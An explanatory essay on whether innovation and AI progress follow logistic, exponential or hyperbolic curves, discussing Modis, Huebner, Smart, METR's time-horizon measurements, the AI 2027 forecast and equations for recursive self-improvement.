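Some researchers think that innovation as a whole, like the use of a single technology, follows a logistic curve, and that the acceleration of past centuries was only its first half. The futurist John Smart accepts the acceleration but compares it to the growth of an organism, which follows a course set largely in advance.

### Two ceilings behind the same early data

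The growth rate of a logistic curve falls in a straight line as the quantity x approaches its ceiling K:

growth rate = r (1 - x/K)

Here r is the growth rate when x is tiny. When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling K, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, so early data contain very little information about K. The table compares a curve with a ceiling of 100 and an r of 10% a year, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and an r of 9.7%, and an exponential that grows at 9.65%.

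| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 25 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 40 | 36 | 46 | 47 |
| 60 | 80 | 252 | 327 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 942 | 15,500 |

For the first 25 years the three curves stay within about 2% of each other, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 100 the two logistic curves differ by a factor of more than nine.

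The higher ceiling fits because a slightly lower r offsets it. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) cites an earlier study by Modis and Alain Debecker that found the same negative correlation between the ceiling and the slope of fitted logistic curves.

The ceiling becomes much easier to estimate once the yearly increase has peaked, because the peak comes when the curve reaches half the ceiling. In the example, this happens in year 46 for the lower curve and year 71 for the higher one. LessWrong's *technological forecasting* states that every real exponential eventually fails, which is a good reason to expect a ceiling but does not show how near it is.

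### How S-curves add up to faster growth

Suppose a technology improves in waves with ceilings of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and each wave reaches its midpoint 20 years after the previous one. Every wave levels off, but the total rises about tenfold every 20 years, roughly exponential growth with a doubling time of six years. Kurzweil explained the long-run growth in computing this way, as a series of paradigms.

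Now suppose the midpoints come in years 0, 40, 60, 70 and 75, and each wave takes half as long as the one before. The total still rises tenfold with each wave, but the midpoints converge on year 80. The result is log-periodic growth, which follows a hyperbola with increasingly rapid oscillations, even though each wave is an S-curve.

The levelling off of one technology is weak evidence against continued acceleration. Overall growth depends on how high the next ceiling is and how soon the next wave starts, and neither can be inferred from the shape of the current one. *long stagnation* quotes the writer Damien Broderick, who described technological change as S-curves that each replace the last as it flattens. He concluded that if they keep accelerating, the future is opaque.

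### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a sum of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The curves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024, and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. On this fit, AI development was fastest around 2024, and the number of well-known systems will roughly double between 2023 and 2040. The present wave, deep learning, fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another. A single logistic curve fitted to the number of AI papers from 2008 to 2023 gives similar dates. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

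The data don't support such a firm conclusion. In both series the midpoint of the current wave falls after the last data point, so the ceiling is still largely a guess. Jin and colleagues also fitted a log-periodic curve, which has a singularity date. Its Akaike score on the count of systems was 168.9, against 168.6 for the three logistic curves and 444 for a single exponential. The logistic curves had a smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%. The count therefore rules out a single steady exponential since 1950, but it is much weaker evidence against a singularity.

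Counts of systems and papers are also a poor measure of what the systems can do, since a weak system counts as much as a strong one. S-curves fitted to measured abilities, such as the time horizons of AI models, are more relevant. The forecast assumes that no fourth wave begins, although Jin and colleagues expect one eventually and find that each earlier wave began before the previous one had ended.

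### Modis's bell curve

Modis applies the logistic curve to all of history. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Because he keeps only the most important milestones, he treats them all as equally important. The complexity each one adds is then inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so shrinking gaps mean that each milestone adds more complexity than the last. If accumulated complexity follows a logistic curve, the complexity added by each milestone follows a bell curve. He fits this bell curve against each milestone's number in the list, not its date.

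In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), he fitted both a logistic curve and an exponential to 28 milestones that began with the Big Bang. He kept the logistic because of "the quality of the fits and common sense", and concluded that complexity was already growing about as fast as it ever would. The two fits gave very different dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
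|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

"Exponential" is a confusing name for the last column. Complexity multiplies by about 2.1 at every milestone, so the gaps between milestones shrink by the same ratio and the dates converge in about 2021, as they would on a hyperbola.

Modis published an update in 2022 and posted it online in 2024 as *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024). He judged that none of the five milestones in the exponential column had appeared, and that nothing comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy had emerged for 25 years. He kept his 2002 conclusion. He suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering for 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life for 2078.

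The missing milestones are good evidence against that fit but weaker evidence against acceleration in general. Korotayev's hyperbola, fitted to nearly the same list, had a singularity date of 2029 and implied only two new milestones by 2022.

In a 2025 paper, Modis counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet or the printing press. It came ten years before the date forecast by the logistic model and 14 years after the exponential model's date, so the logistic forecast was closer. He then refitted the bell curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. The new fit places the next milestones in about 2050 to 2052, 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163. AI should add about as much complexity as the Internet did, and each later milestone should add less.

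This forecast depends on a downturn that has not yet appeared in the data. The last four gaps in the list of 14 are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, none longer than the one before. Modis acknowledges that complexity rose purely exponentially from one milestone to the next until the Renaissance, so the last few gaps largely determine where the curve bends. A new milestone before 2030 would leave a gap of less than seven years and contradict the bell curve. If the next one comes in 2050, the gap will be 27 years, almost the same as the last, and the predicted lengthening will not be clear until the 2080s.

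Modis's result also depends on which milestones he counts. In a 2012 chapter, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list, he doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. His latest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), puts social media in the same milestone as AI.

The 2026 paper also gives Modis's physical argument for a peak. Entropy, a measure of disorder, keeps rising in a closed system, but complexity rises and then falls. Cream resting on coffee and a uniform mixture of the two are both easy to describe, but the swirls that form during mixing are not. Modis treats complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, which peaks halfway through the process.

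The analogy makes an eventual peak plausible for a closed system, but human society isn't closed, because the sun keeps supplying it with energy. Even in a closed system, the analogy would not show that the peak comes now rather than in a million years. Modis has become more cautious, writing that complexity "may be" at its peak and calling the milestones a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure.

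He also points to world population, which had its largest yearly increase in 1997 according to his logistic fit. That is about 25 years before the peak in complexity, roughly the time a newborn takes to start contributing new ideas. The timing suggests a link, but two bell curves can easily peak a generation apart by chance.

In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, David LePoire notes that Modis's milestones fit either the first half of a logistic curve or an approach to a singularity. He relates the singularity to a simple model in which progress continually speeds up further progress, and the logistic curve to one in which limits on learning and energy bring a tipping point. In a nested version, short logistic phases follow one another inside a much longer logistic curve, getting shorter up to its midpoint and longer after it. Past the midpoint, the account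 predicts slower growth rather than collapse, a prediction that would fail if the phases kept getting shorter. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* describes how such a slowdown might bring less stress for people and organisations, less equipment that becomes obsolete early, and more time to test new technology before deploying it.

### Innovations per head

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) counted innovations directly, using a published history of science and technology that lists 8,583 important events. Huebner, a physicist who worked at a US Navy weapons centre in California, took the 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century, divided each year's number by world population, and fitted a bell curve adjusted for population growth.

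The curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people. In 2024 it falls below three, the highest rate he found for the Dark Ages. He added up all the innovations under the curve, past and future, and estimated that humanity had reached 85% of the economic limit of technology in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. He also suggested that the limit might lie in the human brain, not in technology.

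Huebner told the journalist Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that he was not predicting a new Dark Age, because a much larger population would still produce far more innovations in total. His fitted rate of innovation per person peaks in 1873. Multiplying it by world population moves the peak to around 1980, at about 41 events a year, compared with about 21 in 1873 and about 23 in 2024.

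Huebner defended dividing by population as a cautious choice. Income per person grew 9.6-fold in the twentieth century and population only 3.8-fold, so dividing by income would make the decline steeper. He also thought the list overstated innovation in recent decades, since it counts 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions.

But most of the world's people have never had much chance to appear in such a list. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* that a single continent or a few countries produced over half of the world's innovations through much of history. Suppose 400 million people in the innovating countries produced 20 important innovations a year in 1900, when world population was 1.6 billion. If those countries had grown to 900 million people by 2000 and stayed equally inventive, they would have produced 45 a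 year. Innovations per head of world population would still have fallen by about 40%, because world population had reached 6.1 billion. Modis (2005) made a similar objection in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, that innovators are a shrinking share of the world's people.

Huebner anticipated this problem and also calculated the number of patents granted to US residents per head of the US population. That rate peaked in 1916 and then fell, with a recovery in the 1990s. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that Smart checked newer figures and found that the rate had climbed back to 95% of its peak. Patents are a poor measure of innovation over a century. However, this was Huebner's only series that avoided the problem with world population, and it does not show a lasting decline.

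Other replies concerned the list of events, which Kurzweil told Adler was arbitrary. Smart accepted Huebner's findings but argued that progress increasingly happens out of sight, such as in the computing used to design and build a car. Huebner answered that an innovation nobody writing the history of technology notices is probably minor. But many small improvements can add up to a very large one. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler proposed measuring abilities directly, such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and noted that only some of them had improved exponentially. Drexler's test is better because it doesn't depend on what historians find memorable.

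Smart also offered an explanation for a real decline. People may care less about new technology once it has met their needs and turn to personal growth instead, according to *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), a forum post about Smart's review.

Huebner's figures have some independent support. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites a 2012 comparison by Woodley, who found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. However, Murray's inventory stops in 1950, so it can't confirm the steep decline that Huebner found after that date.

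A long fall in innovations per head is plausible and fits the evidence that research productivity has declined. A limit on the total number of innovations is much more doubtful. Huebner compared a bell curve with exponential growth in the innovation rate, and a bell curve always implies a finite total. If the rate per head fell for a while and then settled at a lower level, the total would have no such limit. Huebner himself listed AI among the inventions that might reverse the decline.

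### Smart's developmental account

Smart, who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, expects a technological singularity between 2040 and 2080. He bases his explanation on biology. Identical twins have different fingerprints but grow the same organs in the same order. Smart calls the unpredictable differences evolution and the predictable sequence development. He thinks both processes shape the universe, and that the rise of intelligence and then of technology is part of its development.

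The claim about evolution, that new forms arise through unpredictable exploration, implies that independent histories should differ in their details. Close agreement in those details would count against the claim, but hardly anyone expects such agreement, so the test is easy to pass.

The claim about development is riskier, because it implies that independent histories should reach the same main stages. Smart cites convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar solutions. Human history provides a partial test. People in the Americas developed farming and cities without contact with the Old World, as the claim predicts, but Tasmanians lost tools that their ancestors had. A supporter could still call farming a stage of development and the loss of tools a local accident. To make the claim testable, Smart would have to list the stages before looking at a new case and say how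 many exceptions would refute it.

Smart's third claim is the easiest to measure. He argues that acceleration continues because each computation uses less space, time, energy and matter, a trend he calls STEM compression, and engineers can track all four quantities. The claim would be doubtful if they stopped falling for decades while demand for computing stayed high and physical limits were still far away. So far, computing has mostly moved in the direction Smart describes.

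Compression can continue without accelerating. The energy needed for a computation could fall by the same percentage every year, or by a smaller percentage each year, and Smart would still be right that it is falling. He needs a further argument to show that the improvement speeds up. The price-performance of computing has recently improved more slowly than it did around 2000.

Smart extends the trend to its physical extreme in his "transcension hypothesis". He proposes that advanced civilisations move into ever denser and more efficient computing instead of spreading through space, until they approach the density of black holes. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. Discovering a civilisation spreading between stars would count heavily against the idea. Continuing to find nothing supports it only weakly, because astronomers would also find nothing if there were no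 other civilisations. The Acceleration Studies Foundation says it believes the data show this "inner space" future, but that claim is far too strong. Smart is more careful in his summary of a 2008 paper, where he asks whether his hypotheses are valid models or "unsupportable speculation" and answers that time will tell.

A constrained path also need not be a good one. Smart describes people as "selective catalysts, not controllers" of technological development and tells them to expect great things from it. A critic writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, asks why they shouldn't expect hideous things instead, if what people learn doesn't affect the process.

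## Whether measured AI progress is speeding up

METR, a research non-profit, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. These time horizons have grown from about two seconds in 2019 to about 27 hours in November 2026, and their growth has been faster since about 2024. It is less clear whether that growth is still accelerating, or whether hours of human work are a suitable scale for judging this.

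### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

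For each model, they fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's time horizon. The same curve gives the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, which is four to six times shorter than h.

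A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

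Each model's estimated horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, according to a note on the measure's limits by METR (2026). The growth rate is less uncertain, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. One of the last models they tested, OpenAI's o3, was already significantly above the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

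METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of many of the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used new and much longer tasks and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | Original 170 | 207 days |
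| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 228, with original results for the oldest models | 196 days |
| The same | Since 2023 | 228 | 131 days |
| The same | Since 2024 | 228 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Public models up to late 2026 | Extended with longer tasks | About 110 days |

The pattern in the three January figures could come from continuous acceleration or from a single change of pace. Suppose the horizon doubled every 7 months from 2019 to the end of 2023, and every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. The average doubling time would be 5.4 months measured from January 2019, 4.2 months from January 2023 and 3.5 months from January 2024. It would fall only because the later windows contain less of the slow period.

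The November doubling time is longer than the January one for models since 2024, so the published estimates do not show doubling times that keep shrinking. They fit somewhat better with a change from one steady rate to another. This evidence is weak because the task sets differ. For models since 2024, METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days and the January set gave 89, a difference about as large as the one between January and November. The January tasks steepened the trend because they cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

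Rates for single years are even less reliable. METR's doubling time of 109 days for 2024 and 2025 combined is shorter than either of Greenblatt's yearly figures, partly because METR's figure includes models released after August 2025.

Epoch AI tested for a break in trend on several measures of AI ability and found acceleration on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. It found none on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, but that test had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models. Programs can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct answers. The faster progress may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

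Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that level around September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months.

### The curve in AI 2027

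*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Its supporting forecast extended METR's trend in two ways, one with a constant doubling time and one in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and n doublings take

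40 × (1 - 0.9^n) months

If the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take 26 months. Twenty doublings, a millionfold increase, take 35 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time remaining until then, so the points lie on a hyperbola. Its growth exponent is about 1.15, much closer to the exponent of 1 for exponential growth than to von Foerster's exponent of about 2.

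An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would mean only that a model succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. The authors also argued that later doublings should be easier, since a two-year project requires few skills beyond those needed for a one-year project.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the curve, partly because its singularity date does not depend on how capable AI already is. In the example, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months whether the horizon starts at an hour or a second. In the equation dx/dt = k x^p, a smaller starting value delays the singularity, but the forecast used the same first doubling time for any starting horizon.

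This also affects when the curve reaches a given target. A model whose horizon is 64 times shorter needs six more doublings to get there. At a constant four months each, those doublings add two years. On the AI 2027 curve, they add only six and a half months if the target was originally ten doublings away.

titotal also objected that the authors' reasons supported some kind of speeding up but not this formula. The authors accepted that titotal had found real errors and revised their model, but they kept a superexponential version. They argued that an AI able to match people on tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. That is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually if such an AI is possible. It does not show that the steepening has begun, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter.

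The first results fell below the superexponential curve. In a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), commenters compared the scenario with METR's results for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with the four hours projected for the end of the year. Scores on a test of fixing real software bugs were also lower than projected, at about 75% rather than 85% by the end of August.

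By late 2026, another part of the scenario looked too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the research speed-up that METR found at the AI company Anthropic several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. But research speed and task length are different quantities, so this is not evidence for the horizon curve.

METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, does not settle whether progress is speeding up either. If the curve in the example had started in April 2025, then in late November 2026 its next doubling would take about two months, well below METR's figure. But a measured doubling time is an average over some period, and the curve's average from April 2025 to November 2026 would be about 3.1 months. That is too close to 3.6 to rule out a gentle acceleration.

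### A hyperbola with a near singularity

Soon after GPT-5's release, a writer on LessWrong fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons. The singularity date was 6 November 2025 if the horizon was inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, 6 May 2026 if inversely proportional to the square of that time, and 15 November 2026 if inversely proportional to its cube. The last date is two days after the one from von Foerster's population model. The hyperbolas appeared to fit much better than an exponential.

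Another writer checked the code and found the comparison unfair. The code fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then measured all the errors in the original units. When the second writer fitted both curves in the original units, the exponential's total squared error was about half that of the hyperbola with the square. Fitting both in logarithms also favoured the exponential. The first writer accepted the correction.

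The original results already contained some evidence against a near singularity. The hyperbola's error kept falling as the power rose, all the way to 40, and hyperbolas approach an exponential as the power rises. The original analysis kept the power at 3 or below because powers in physics are usually small. All three dates have now passed, and the longest horizon METR has reported is about 27 hours.

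METR likewise found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fit the data much better than a plain hyperbola or a straight line.

Gentler forms of acceleration are much harder to exclude. The second LessWrong writer found that a double exponential fit almost as well as an exponential. In a 2026 analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss found that four shapes for the trend, including one that levels off, fit METR's data equally well but gave considerably different forecasts. With an exponential, the 95% range for when AI would reach a horizon of 125 years of human work was June 2031 to October 2033. With a curve whose logarithm rises quadratically, which is superexponential but never becomes infinite, the range was July 2028 to March 2032.

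### A slowdown that did not arrive

Levelling off has been just as hard to predict. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's chart in early 2026 and forecast a slowdown. The next model released exceeded their forecast.

METR does not fit logistic curves, because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in early data greatly change the estimated ceiling. The Wharton forecast had this problem. One model above the curve is strong evidence against a slowdown at that date, though it does not show that growth will never slow.

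The essay suggests that someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, the AI trend would last another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. This is a reasonable reply to people who assume the trend must bend soon. But the essay counts from the last time a trend changed shape, so if the growth rate changed around 2024, the rule gives an even chance of another change within about two years, which could be a slowdown or a further speed-up.

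Individual models have also surprised forecasters, but a jump between two models is poor evidence of a new growth rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra recalls forecasting a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, which made the forecast look much too low. By November, the best reading was about 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

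### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

On a chart of time horizons, going from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, and fitted a spline (a flexible curve) to the relation between that difficulty and the time humans take.

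Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do 3-minute tasks therefore needed only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, while the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder. This curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight-line assumption.

The leading models passed through this flat stretch between early 2023 and early 2025, around when growth seems to have sped up, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from the tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R-squared of 0.996. This suggests that the flat stretch distorts some individual horizons but doesn't remove the overall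 trend.

They warn that longer tasks may also have flat or steep stretches. This is a particular concern for the latest estimates. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimated times for the others. It considered horizons above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

Errors in the human completion times affect the growth rate less than they affect individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the times to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Individual horizons moved by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth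 rate. For example, METR might have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### A straight line in other units

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*. Saying that AI capability is accelerating requires a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of heating. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

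The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, rises in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizons, measured in hours, rise exponentially. Lewis regards these as the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. If hours were a literal scale of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

The choice of units can even create a singularity. Suppose an AI model makes fatal mistakes at random while it works, and engineers reduce the number of mistakes per hour by the same amount every year. Its time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing without a fatal mistake, is 0.693 divided by that number. The mistake rate falls steadily and reaches zero after a finite number of years, and the time horizon goes to infinity as it does.

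| Year | Fatal mistakes per 10 hours of work | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 | 4 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 1 | 6.9 hours |
| 5 | 0 | Infinite |

The mistake rate falls in a straight line, while the horizon follows a hyperbola with its singularity in year 5. Both columns describe the same machine, so whether its progress looks steady or explosive depends on which one is plotted.

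Lewis's objection is convincing against claims about capability in general, but weaker against a claim about one stated unit. Whether models will complete month-long software tasks by 2028 is a clear question with practical consequences, even if nobody can say how much more capable such a model would be. Similar breaks in trend on several tests also make it less likely that the acceleration is an artifact of one peculiar scale. But Lewis points out that people design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, so different measures may share a distortion.

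### Shorter horizons in company data

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons on METR's scale with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon for the best models of September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

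Naam's gap is probably too large. He derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement. METR's best figure in November was about 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it would be roughly 5 to 7 hours, or about 20 to 35 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file. Such tasks could account for much of the remaining gap. Suppose that a model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, the model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that cuts its 80% horizon to a twenty-fifth of the original 50% horizon.

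Other tests still support Naam's main point that current models are less capable at real work than their time horizons suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in METR's November update also had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of these tests useful.

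Lower performance does not by itself mean slower improvement. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR-based forecasts implied matters more to the question of acceleration, but the comparison covers only June to October 2026, about one doubling at METR's latest rate.

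## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. This is the main reason to expect AI progress to keep accelerating, but curves fitted to time horizons leave it out. Several models describe this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, with equations. The loop resembles the older one between population and invention, with digital researchers in place of people.

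### Solomonoff's digital researchers

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and digital researchers take over making them faster. When the hardware doubles in speed, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years and so on, which adds up to 4 years. The philosopher Toby Ord gives this simplified version of an argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

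The original argument, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), has more researchers instead of faster ones. Let c be the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, as a multiple of the human ones. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then

dc/dt = R x

growth rate of x = 0.173 c

The constant 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years if c stays at 1. Together, the equations give

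dc/dt = 0.087 (c² - 1) + R

For large c this is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at the starting price, c becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to ten thousand human brains would cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would put the singularity in about 2036. He expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years, though not literally infinite growth. He noted that the forecast depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially.

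The argument also works with much weaker speed-ups. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows only exponentially, but if it grows with the square of knowledge, because better technology makes computers both faster and more numerous, there is a singularity. In the squared case, successive units of knowledge take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 years, while in the proportional case they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, and the sum grows slowly but without limit.

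### Running the loop on software

Faster chips need new factories as well as new ideas, so many recent models hold hardware fixed and look at software alone. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a system does with a given amount of computing power. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If they are as capable as people, the total amount of research labour is

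L = C A

Jones's equation for the growth of ideas was dA/dt = d L^m A^(1-b), where m measures how much extra researchers help and b how much harder ideas become to find. Replacing L with C A gives

dA/dt = d C^m A^(1+m-b)

With C fixed, the growth exponent is 1 + m - b, so growth accelerates only if m exceeds b. Because a 1% improvement in software provides only 1% more AI labour, this condition is stricter than the one for the old population loop, where b could be nearly three times m.

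Small differences between m and b have large effects. In the table, the first doubling of A takes four months.

| m | b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 29% shorter | 13 months | After 14 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 30 months | After 60 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same | 40 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 7% longer | 56 months | Never |

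Economists usually put m at or below 1, but Solomonoff expected it to be higher for machines. He thought that doubling the size of one large machine would much more than double its output, because its parts can share everything, whereas scientists can share their thoughts only by talking and writing.

Ord points out that this model describes cheaper AI labour, not more intelligent AI. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

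### Is m greater than b?

When research input and software efficiency both grow exponentially, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input equals m/b. The loop therefore accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research input.

For technology as a whole, the ratio of productivity growth to growth in research input is far too low for research to keep speeding itself up. *Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, uses US data from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. The paper's fuller statistical model gives about 0.25. If software behaved like the rest of the economy, each doubling would take much longer than the last.

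Software may well behave differently, but its ratio is hard to measure. For a chess program, research input could mean the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster. If efficiency doubles every year, the narrow count every nine months and the broad count every two years, the ratio is 0.75 on the narrow count and 2 on the broad one, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. Larger experiments also contribute to software progress, so an estimate that attributes all the progress to researchers overstates their productivity.

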